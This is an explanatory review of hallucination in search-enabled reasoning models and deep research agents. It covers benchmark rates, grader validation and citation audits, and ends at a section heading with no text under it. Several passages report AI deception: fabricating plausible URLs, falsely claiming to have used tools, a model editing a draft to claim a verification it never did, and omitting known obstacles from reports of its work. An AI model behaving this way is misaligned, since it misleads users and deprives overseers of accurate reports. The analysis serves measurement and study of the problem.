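# Hallucination in tool-using reasoning models and deep research agents since 2024

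## What a hallucination is when a model can search the web

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots answered without searching the web. Each gave a plausible title, a year and a university, but none got the title or the year right.

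Since 2024, developers have released models that search the web while they work, and deep research products that return long reports with citations. These systems still state falsehoods, and they may also cite sources that don't exist or don't support the claim. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. For a system that cites sources, the term has to cover unsupported statements too, because readers rely on the citation as well as the claim.

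### Reasoning models, rewards and search tools

Developers build a language model in two stages, first fitting it to a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adjusting its behavior (post-training). For the models discussed here, the important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader, which can be a person or another model, scores the attempts. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the company's reasoning models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes.

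Much of this training uses an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer or report. On a math problem, a correct final number earns the reward even if the working contains an error. Similarly, in a research task, if the grader checks only the answer, a model that guessed correctly earns the same score as one that read the right page.

A language model cannot open a web page by itself. It writes a command, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early system of this kind, let the model send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, or stop and answer. Later tools can do more, but the model still receives everything from the web as text, which may be a full article, a two-line search snippet or an error message.

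### One deep research run

A deep research agent is a system that plans, searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI released one in February 2025, and its post *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that a run takes 5 to 30 minutes. The post also includes logs of real runs, in which a second, smaller model has summarized the chain of thought for display. The logs are therefore shorter than the full trajectory, which is the complete record of an agent's plans, searches, notes and final report.

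In one of them, a researcher asked how glassy polymers absorb mixtures of gases differently from single gases, how a standard equation called the dual-mode model predicts the absorption of mixtures, and why those predictions go wrong. The researcher limited the agent to openly available sources.

The model wrote a one-line plan to gather information on both kinds of absorption and immediately ran a search. One result came from the publisher MDPI; the model wrote that it was "probably open access" and opened it. Two equations on that page seemed to be images, so the model considered fetching the PDF instead. It ran another search to confirm that a 1980 paper matched a title it had seen in a reference. One query led it to consider a connection with superconducting cables, which were unrelated to the request. A university repository page looked as if it might not display properly, and the model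 turned to a search result whose snippet described the equation.

Between searches, the model wrote notes, including one that carbon dioxide in a mixture reduces how much methane the polymer takes up. It then proposed sections and organized the content, and only after that picked four numbered results to cite. The finished text had several dense paragraphs with equations and a list of sources.

Even in this short log, a report could go wrong at several points. The model may rely on a search snippet instead of the page, misread an equation that did not load, or attach a claim to the wrong item in a list of twenty or more search results. OpenAI says the model learned in training both to search and to cite specific sentences and passages.

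OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) outlines that training. The company started from an early version of o3, a reasoning model, and built new datasets of browsing tasks. Through reinforcement learning on these tasks, the model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files, and combine information from many websites into a specific finding or a full report. Some tasks had a known correct answer. A question of this kind in GAIA, a public test for AI systems, requires finding the one paper among a journal's 2012 conference papers that does not mention plasmons, and naming the nano-compound it studies. Other tasks were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A reasoning model graded each response against the known answer or the rubric.

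This is an outcome reward. A grader with the correct answer can check whether the response matches it, but can't use that answer to check whether another sentence in the report is true or whether the page cited for it contains the claim. A rubric could include such a check, but the grader would then need a way to open the page. OpenAI's description doesn't specify whether its rubrics did this, though it says post-training "may also reward factuality." OpenAI lists two measures specifically against hallucination: training the model to rely more on search, and linking to sources in the text so that users can verify them.

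At launch, OpenAI said that the agent still sometimes invented facts or drew wrong inferences, though notably less often than its existing ChatGPT models. It could also mistake rumors for authoritative information, and it often failed to convey how uncertain it was. This describes the original product; by February 2026, OpenAI had moved deep research to a model based on GPT-5.2, according to Wikipedia's *ChatGPT Deep Research*.

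### Four different failures

"Hallucination" covers several failures that need different checks. Suppose a user asks a deep research agent for a report on the tidal barrier at Orrinmouth, an invented town. The report might contain any of the following.

- A false claim. The report gives the barrier's opening year as 1987, and it opened in 1991.
- A source that does not exist. The report cites an "Orrinmouth Harbour Board Annual Review" and gives a web address for it, but the board never published one.
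- A real source that does not support the claim. The report says that the barrier halved flood losses and cites the town's 1990 budget. The budget is real. It gives the cost of construction and has nothing on flood losses.
- A false report of having used a tool. The report says that the agent downloaded tide readings and averaged them in Python, while the trajectory contains no download and no calculation.

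A link that does not load may be hallucinated or stale. A hallucinated URL also has no record in a web archive, so it probably never existed. A stale URL once worked, and the source behind it may have been good. Misattribution is citing a real source that does not back the specific claim, and such a citation lacks citation support.

Early cases included both invented sources and imagined tools. Futurism reported that o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2024, was preparing a list of references with no way to look them up. Its chain of thought reads, "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones." Outside testers hired by OpenAI to probe deep research found chains of thought in which the model reasoned as if it had access to particular external tools that it did not have.

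The failures can also occur separately. The Orrinmouth report could give the correct opening year but cite an invented review for it. It could also repeat a local newspaper's mistake and cite a page that fully supports the false claim. A program that tests links would catch the invented review but miss the newspaper's error. Detecting a misattribution requires reading the cited page, and detecting a false report of tool use requires reading the trajectory, which most users never see in full.

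### How to count hallucinations

The simplest tests use short questions with one correct answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, released a widely used set of 4,326 such questions called SimpleQA. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. As shares of all the questions asked, these marks give three measures:

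- accuracy, the share that the model answers correctly
- hallucination rate, the share that it answers incorrectly
- abstention rate, the share on which it says "I don't know" or otherwise gives no answer

The three percentages add up to 100%, so each one makes sense only alongside the other two. The first results from Wei and colleagues, for models without search, are an example.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate |
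|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models but was almost useless as a source of answers. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy by nine points but gave far more wrong answers, because it almost never declined. Wei and colleagues therefore also report "correct given attempted," the share of attempted questions that a model answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.5% on this measure, and GPT-4o scored less than 40%.

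Abstention varies just as widely among reasoning models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post with the same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports abstention rates on SimpleQA of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for the older o4-mini. The system card for o4-mini lists 20% accuracy and a 79% hallucination rate on the same test. These two figures and the 1% abstention rate add up to 100%, which confirms that OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions. The best-known hallucination rate, 33% for o3 on questions about people, comes from a test with search turned off. With search on, the rate was 2.4%.

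Errors in a long report need to be counted by claim, because one response can contain dozens of claims, most of them true. The claim-level error rate is the share of factual claims in a response that are false. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, reports both this rate and the share of responses with at least one major error. The two figures were 12.7% and 22.0% for o3, and 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. An average gpt-5-thinking response contained about seven correct claims, so a 4.5% error rate means roughly one false claim for every three responses. Most of those false claims were therefore either minor or concentrated in a few responses.

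At a given error rate per claim, a longer report is more likely to contain an error. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, a report with 200 claims will contain two false ones on average and has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. A product with a low error rate per claim can therefore still make an error in most of its reports. For the same reason, a hallucination rate per question is not comparable to an error rate per claim, although news coverage often compares them. Wei and colleagues restricted SimpleQA to short answers to make measurement tractable, and left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones.

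### Would the means to check be a cure?

One account attributes the hallucinations that remain after post-training to human feedback. In the standard procedure, human raters compare two responses and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Raters who cannot check the facts have to judge responses by how they read. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the language model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

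The rater-limited explanation, as we will call it, is that models trained on feedback hallucinate because the people or models grading them cannot check the facts. If this is right, giving graders a verification tool should remove the reward for fabrication. A verification tool is anything that lets a model, a grader or a reader check a claim or citation against evidence, such as a search engine, a link checker or a second agent that checks facts.

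Two projects tried a version of this remedy before reasoning models existed. Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT collect quotes as it browsed, so that raters could judge accuracy without doing their own research. Raters preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. But raters still found subtle hallucinations hard to spot, and the team warned that the procedure rewarded the model for cherry-picking references that raters would find convincing.

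*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) went further with GopherCite, a system that could be forced to quote its sources word for word, which ruled out invented quotations. Raters found its answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. It showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because a quotation can support a false claim.

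The rater-limited explanation has two main alternatives. The first is from Kalai and colleagues, who argue that tests and training reward guessing over admitting ignorance, even when a model can search, if the search doesn't yield a confident answer. The second is that combining many sources is hard. This has some early support from WebGPT, whose remaining falsehoods were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or synthesizing what it had read.

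These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If models fabricate because graders cannot check their claims, then training with graders that can search and read the cited pages should make models fabricate much less. If models fabricate because guessing is rewarded, better-equipped graders will help little until "I found no answer" scores higher than a wrong answer. If the main difficulty is synthesis, errors should persist even when the model has the right pages and the grader rewards the right behavior.

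## Developers' tests with search turned off and on

The simplest way to measure how search affects hallucination is to ask a model the same questions with search on and off. OpenAI did this with o3. It published the two sets of scores three months apart, in documents about different products, and the scores without search became far better known.

### The April 2025 scores

PersonQA is a set of questions about publicly available facts about people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported PersonQA scores without search for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and for the older o1. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that a model abstained on every question it got neither right nor wrong.

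| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions attempted | Attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |

o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also about twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall," which produces more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to size, because smaller models know less about the world. It also said that more research was needed to understand the cause.

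Splitting the hallucination rate into two factors helps test the comment about o3. The rate is the share of questions attempted multiplied by the share of attempts that are wrong, which gives 0.63 × 0.254 = 0.16 for o1 and 0.92 × 0.359 = 0.33 for o3. If o3's attempts had been wrong as often as o1's, its hallucination rate would have been about 23%. By this calculation, about 7 points of the 17-point rise come from answering more questions, and the other 10 from more errors per attempt.

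However, the split depends on which change comes first in the calculation. A model that attempted as many questions as o1 but made as many errors per attempt as o3 would also have had a hallucination rate of about 23%. In that order, the higher error rate accounts for 7 points and answering more questions accounts for 10. It's fairer to say that each change contributed roughly half.

Even this may understate the effect of answering more questions. A model presumably declines the questions where its confidence is lowest, so the extra questions o3 attempted were probably harder than average. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If the two models did equally well on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, o3 got 41% of the extra questions right, and its higher error rate per attempt came entirely from questions that o1 had skipped. In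 that case, o3 could answer more questions correctly than o1 but was less likely to say "I don't know." Confirming this would require question-by-question results.

o3 also looks less unusual when compared with other models. In its February 2025 card for deep research, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate on PersonQA. GPT-4o was therefore wrong on 37.5% of the questions it attempted, slightly more than o3. The small reasoning model o3-mini had a hallucination rate of only 15%, but it attempted just 37% of the questions and got 41% of those wrong. The February card gave o1 an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20%, which would make the rise in hallucination rate from o1 to o3 13 points instead of 17. OpenAI tests the latest version of each released model, so the baseline can change between cards.

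On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from Wei and colleagues, o1 scored 47% with a 44% hallucination rate, and o3 scored 49% with a 51% hallucination rate. o1 declined 9% of the questions, while o3 declined essentially none. Per hundred questions, o3 gave about nine more answers than o1, for a net increase of two right answers and seven wrong ones.

### The same questions with search on

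In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with a browser the model can operate. Because the agent can always go online, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with a version of o3 that could also browse. The card attributes o3's worse scores in April to the lack of browsing.

| System | Test | Search off: accuracy / hallucination rate | Search on: accuracy / hallucination rate |
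|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | PersonQA | 59% / 33% | 96.6% / 2.4% |
| o3 | SimpleQA | 49% / 51% | 95.4% / 4.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | PersonQA | not applicable | 94.3% / 4.3% |
| ChatGPT agent | SimpleQA | not applicable | 91.4% / 7.9% |

With search, o3's hallucination rate fell by more than 90% on both tests. The 33% rate without search is a poor guide to how often o3 hallucinated when it could look things up, but it still matters for some uses, since many developers who build on OpenAI's models don't connect them to a browsing tool.

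With search off or on, o3's right and wrong answers on SimpleQA add up to 100%, so it did not abstain in either setting, and search improved its score only by replacing wrong answers with right ones. When o3 searched and still didn't have the right answer, it answered anyway. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. But only a few percent of o3's answers with search were marked wrong, which is weak evidence, and some of those may not have been wrong.

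Those results are in doubt because the answer keys may be wrong or out of date. OpenAI's deep research agent, which ran on an early version of o3, scored 86% on PersonQA in February, with a 13% hallucination rate. OpenAI reviewed the errors and found that some of the agent's answers were accurate and the test set was out of date. For instance, the agent could correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the answer key listed. OpenAI also checked ChatGPT agent's SimpleQA results by hand and found that its more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, including places where Wikipedia may be wrong. o3 had not run into these flaws, so part of its lead over ChatGPT agent may come from having done less research.

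Google DeepMind and Google Research later built SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, partly because the original SimpleQA contained noisy and incorrect labels. A few bad labels hardly matter when a model gets half the questions wrong, but they may account for a large share of its errors when it gets only 3% or 4% wrong. For the same reason, the drop on PersonQA from 13% for deep research to 2.4% for o3 does not establish a fivefold improvement in five months. OpenAI said in February that it would need to examine the answers more carefully in future versions of the test.

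Both tests also suit a search engine, because each answer is already published, often on a single page, and the model only has to find and repeat it. SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so a browsing model could in principle find the answer key. OpenAI raised this kind of contamination when discussing its tests of dangerous capabilities, but it mentions no check for it in the two hallucination tests. The results are good evidence that most of o3's short-answer errors came from missing information. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that has to choose which of a hundred facts to put in a report.

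### Long answers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes tests closer to that task. OpenAI took prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact's questions, written by a language model, ask for a detailed response about a specific object, such as a person or place, or a broad concept. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. There is no answer key for a biography, so OpenAI used o3 as the grader. First, o3 listed every factual claim in the response that was relevant to the prompt. Then separate instances of o3 took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

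The table gives claim-level error rates. GPT-4o appears only in the test without search.

| Model | LongFact, concepts (off / on) | LongFact, objects (off / on) | FActScore (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / – | 1.1% / – | 5.6% / – |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.1% | 9.6% / 4.1% | 37.7% / 5.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 1.9% | 7.8% / 2.1% |
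| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles that a model may not have memorized. It cut o3's error rate by about three-quarters on biographies but only about a quarter on LongFact's broad concepts, where o4-mini made slightly more errors with search than without it. So the reduction of more than 90% on PersonQA doesn't carry over to longer answers, and how much search helps seems to depend on what share of the errors come from facts the model never learned.

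In OpenAI's tests, o3 with search was no more accurate than GPT-4o without it, although GPT-4o is older and had no reasoning training. On LongFact, 4.5% to 5.1% of o3's claims were false, compared with about 1% of GPT-4o's. On FActScore, the two were about equally accurate.

The published figures are consistent with several explanations. GPT-4o may have made safer claims. A model that describes photosynthesis in general terms will make fewer errors than one that also names each discoverer and dates each discovery, though the second may be more useful. The charts don't show how many claims each response made or how specific they were. o3's training may also have made it more willing to state details it hadn't checked. Finally, o3 may not have searched for every claim, since OpenAI reports only that browsing was enabled.

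The results for the GPT-5 models suggest that lack of web access was not the main cause of o3's errors. On all three sets of prompts, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search than o3 did with it. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answers only 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, yet with search it made fewer than half as many errors per claim as o3 in every column. It must have used the same sort of tool differently or left out claims it couldn't support.

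SimpleQA results give some support to the second possibility. In the August retest without search, OpenAI recorded 55% accuracy and a 40% hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking, against 54% and 46% for o3. Gpt-5-thinking was barely more accurate than o3 and abstained on only 5% of the questions, yet in long answers it made less than a fifth as many errors per claim. A model can only answer or decline a short question, but in a long answer it can leave out doubtful details, and a per-claim error rate does not count these omissions. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions.

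OpenAI describes the relevant training only in outline. It trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively for current information and, separately, to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge. It also rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting when it couldn't complete a task, including when its browsing tool was disabled. OpenAI doesn't say in the card which of these changes produced the gains in long answers.

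The responses were graded by o3, which may pass errors it would make itself, although search gives it a chance to correct them. This bias would make o3 look better than it is, so it is unlikely to explain o3's poor results. Among the best models, differences in error rate mean little, because a grader that wrongly rejected even one true claim in 200 would account for most of a 0.7% error rate.

### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

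Because benchmark prompts differ from what most people type into ChatGPT, OpenAI also tested the models on prompts representative of real conversations, with browsing enabled. OpenAI's chart covers four models, two of which (GPT-4o and gpt-5-main) are fast models that answer without long reasoning.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
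| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

On ordinary traffic, o3 and GPT-4o had practically the same error rate per claim. o3 made about one more correct claim per response, but slightly more of its responses contained a major error. These numbers also ease the concern that gpt-5-thinking achieved its low error rate by leaving things out. Compared with o3, it made 0.5 fewer correct claims and about 0.8 fewer false claims per response, which seems a good trade for most users.

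o3's 12.7% here doesn't contradict its 2.4% on PersonQA, because the first is a rate per claim and the second a rate per question. The prompts differ too. A ChatGPT user might ask for advice on a lease, a summary of a medical condition or a comparison of two laptops, and the answer will contain claims that no single search would confirm. The chart also doesn't separate responses in which the model searched from those in which it didn't. If o3 answered many of these prompts from memory, some of its errors belong with the April results. There is no matching test with browsing off in the card, so it can't tell us how much search helped on real traffic.

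A language model with web access did the grading here too, marking errors as major or minor. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. After inspecting the disagreements by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader tends to catch more errors than people do.

People disagreed with the grader on one claim in four, which is a lot when the error rates being measured are between 4% and 13%. That much disagreement is also hard to reconcile with a random sample. The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as false, so even if people had rejected all of those flags, that would explain at most about half of the disagreement. For the rest, people would have had to object to claims that the grader accepted, and OpenAI's description suggests the opposite pattern. The most likely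 explanation is that the validation sample contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged. If so, the 75% agreement rate helps show how often a flag is correct, but not how many errors the grader missed.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model, the gap between 12.7% and 4.5% is far too large to come from those mistakes, while the 0.2-point difference between o3 and GPT-4o could easily be noise. But the grader might grade some styles of answer more leniently than others, for example because errors may be easier to find in precise claims than in vague ones. OpenAI's check against human judgments doesn't rule that out.

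By August 2025, OpenAI's grader could check claims in long answers against the web, and OpenAI reported that it did this better than people. Under the rater-limited explanation, training needs a program like this. It is unclear from the card's description of the training whether OpenAI used the grader to train gpt-5-thinking or only to test it.

### OpenAI's tests after GPT-5

The tests have changed too much to compare o3's error rate with that of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest large model.

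Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports figures from the GPT-5.2 system card of December 2025. As before, the prompts resembled ChatGPT conversations and the grader had web access. GPT-5.2 Thinking made false claims at a rate of 0.8%, against 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking had scored 4.5% in August, yet its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The new grader could have split each response into many more claims, or the prompts could have called for longer answers. Either way, GPT-5.2's 0.8% is not comparable to o3's 12.7%.

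Aigazine's figures appear to be results with search on, because the published results without search are higher. The blogger stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, relays Mashable's report of OpenAI's rates without search, which were 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2's rate was lower when it could browse. These rates are presumably shares of responses, not of claims. If both readings are correct, GPT-5.1 hallucinated less than GPT-5 without search but more with it, as 8.8% of GPT-5.1's responses in Aigazine's figures had a major error.

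OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) had no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations. Such tests later returned with different material. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI collected conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often a new model made any factual error in the same conversation and how often it repeated the flagged one. The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on this kind of test, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. Neither card states whether the models could browse during the test.

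OpenAI warns that error rates will be much higher on these conversations than in normal use, because it selected ones that had gone wrong. This selection also favors the newer model if many of the flagged errors came from the baseline model, since the newer one gets a fresh attempt at questions its predecessor is known to have failed. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test will rarely include a plausible but false date in a field the user doesn't know, which is the sort of falsehood that the rater-limited explanation is about.

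OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the last reply, and had another model label the results. It estimated that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. The rate of fabricated facts was very low, but OpenAI cautioned that the labeling model was less precise in that category. A monitor caught a more serious case inside the company, where Sol worked on long tasks with many tools. OpenAI reports that Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, knowing that it had not. The script had assigned the known target value, although Sol had a tool that could have done the calculation.

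OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" with a score of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. This is almost certainly the same test, since the two scores differ by a factor of 2.9. It measures whether the model falsely claims to be able to do something, such as open a file it has no access to, and not whether its statements about the world are true. The scores in the announcement are each model's best result across reasoning effort levels. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the Astra system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

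The most relevant result for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, comes from Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work in which a model receives a detailed brief and a set of source documents. One invented citation or other serious factual mistake is enough to fail an assignment, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A pass also requires meeting every other requirement of the assignment, so the gap isn't a direct measure of hallucination. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports a more specific claim by OpenAI that Astra for Law, a version with its own legal search index, had 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5. Without the underlying counts, it's unclear whether the rate fell from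 two per assignment to one in ten assignments, or from one in ten to almost none.

Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such an omission would mislead readers about what the model had accomplished, even though it isn't a false statement.

### Claude and Gemini

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 appear to have no published pair of scores like o3's, with search off and on for the same questions. Results for slightly earlier Claude and Gemini models show large gains in knowledge without search, and a familiar problem with abstention.

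On SimpleQA Verified, which tests memory alone, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne summarizes Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview and gives that model 70.2% in 2026, up from about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. But in Anthropic's comparison on questions without search, the later Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in o3 more than a year earlier, which suggests that willingness to abstain does not necessarily improve as models become more capable.

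The best recent comparison of different companies' models with search on is FACTS Search, one of four tests in Google's FACTS benchmark. Its questions require looking up specific details or topics missing from the training data. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of these correctly and GPT-5 answered 77.7%. On a separate set of questions answered from memory, they scored 76.4% and 55.8%. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on the search test than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that the older model missed more than a third of the questions. These are large improvements, but Gemini 3 Pro still failed to answer about a sixth of the questions correctly, compared with about a twentieth for o3 on SimpleQA. Search left so few errors on SimpleQA partly because the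 questions were easy to look up.

Another test in the suite gives the model a long document and requires it to answer from that document alone, so failing to find the right page can't explain a wrong answer. If combining and reporting evidence is hard in itself, models should still do badly here. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was much better at searching and at recalling facts.

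## Audits of the citations in deep research reports

When developers test their agents, they mostly score answers and claims and rarely open the pages that a report cites, so much of the evidence about citations comes from outside audits. An auditor can check whether a link exists, whether it leads to the right document, and whether that document supports the claim. Failures are more common at each successive check. In one audit, 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent and 13.3% of those from Google's had probably never existed. In another, roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the citations from leading models didn't support the claims they were cited for.

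### Does the link exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited pages exist. They used reports that the DeepResearch Bench team had already collected from 23 systems, on a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. The paper gives a total of 53,090 links, which appears to cover the whole collection, but it publishes results only for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose links total 23,269. Two of the ten are deep research agents, and the other eight are ordinary models with web search.

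To test the links, a program first requests each address and counts the link as dead if the server doesn't respond or returns any error other than "forbidden", which many academic publishers return to any automated visitor. The program then looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It classifies the link as stale if the archive has a copy from any date and as hallucinated if not.

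| System | Links | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

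Together, the two agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses at a higher rate, but the gap comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. Gemini's agent invented nearly three times as large a share of its links as the same Gemini model did with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search models' average and than every OpenAI search model in the test, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With only two agents, whose rates differ by a factor of four, the test can't establish a rate for agents in general.

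Agents also cite much more, so even a low rate can leave invented links in a report. Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per task and OpenAI's averaged 41. At the rates above, that comes to about 15 hallucinated URLs per report for Gemini and 1.4 for OpenAI.

The archive test can overcount or undercount hallucinated links. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, but the Wayback Machine is missing much of the web, and a real page that went offline before the archive copied it counts as hallucinated. The main test also treats a "too many requests" error as a dead link, even though the page may be live. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to reopen pages that had returned this error, in a sample of doubtful links from their second dataset, 99% were live. The test can also miss invented addresses, because some websites send visitors to the home page when an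 address doesn't exist, and an invented address on such a site would pass as live.

These errors probably don't explain the difference between the two agents. Reddit often blocks automated requests, and most of the 456 Reddit links in the full collection came from Gemini's agent. But even if all 456 had come from that agent and failed the test, they would account for only four percentage points of its 13.3%.

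The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy, which Rao and colleagues see as a sign that the models were not taking addresses from their search results. But the four models had only about 110 dead links between them, and the test could have missed archived copies. If a model's links end in a tracking code, for example, the archive may hold only the plain address, so the test would find no match. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent did have archived copies, so the agent probably found them through a real search with an outdated index.

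The second dataset has 168,021 links, from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answering questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 8.2% overall and ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Among Claude's healthcare links, it was 17.4%. But Rao and colleagues took the links from the search tools' records of results and sources, not from the text of the answers, so the models can't have invented them. The figures therefore mainly measure outdated search indexes and failed requests. They also suggest that several percent of links would fail such a test even if a model copied every address correctly.

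Asking for a long list of references may lead a model to invent some. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study published in July 2026, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17% of the total, all of them after the eleventh item. Nine of the ten were on a broad, emerging topic that required 22 articles. This looks like the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. If the model had found only 15 suitable articles, an honest list would have been shorter than requested.

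### Does it lead to the right document?

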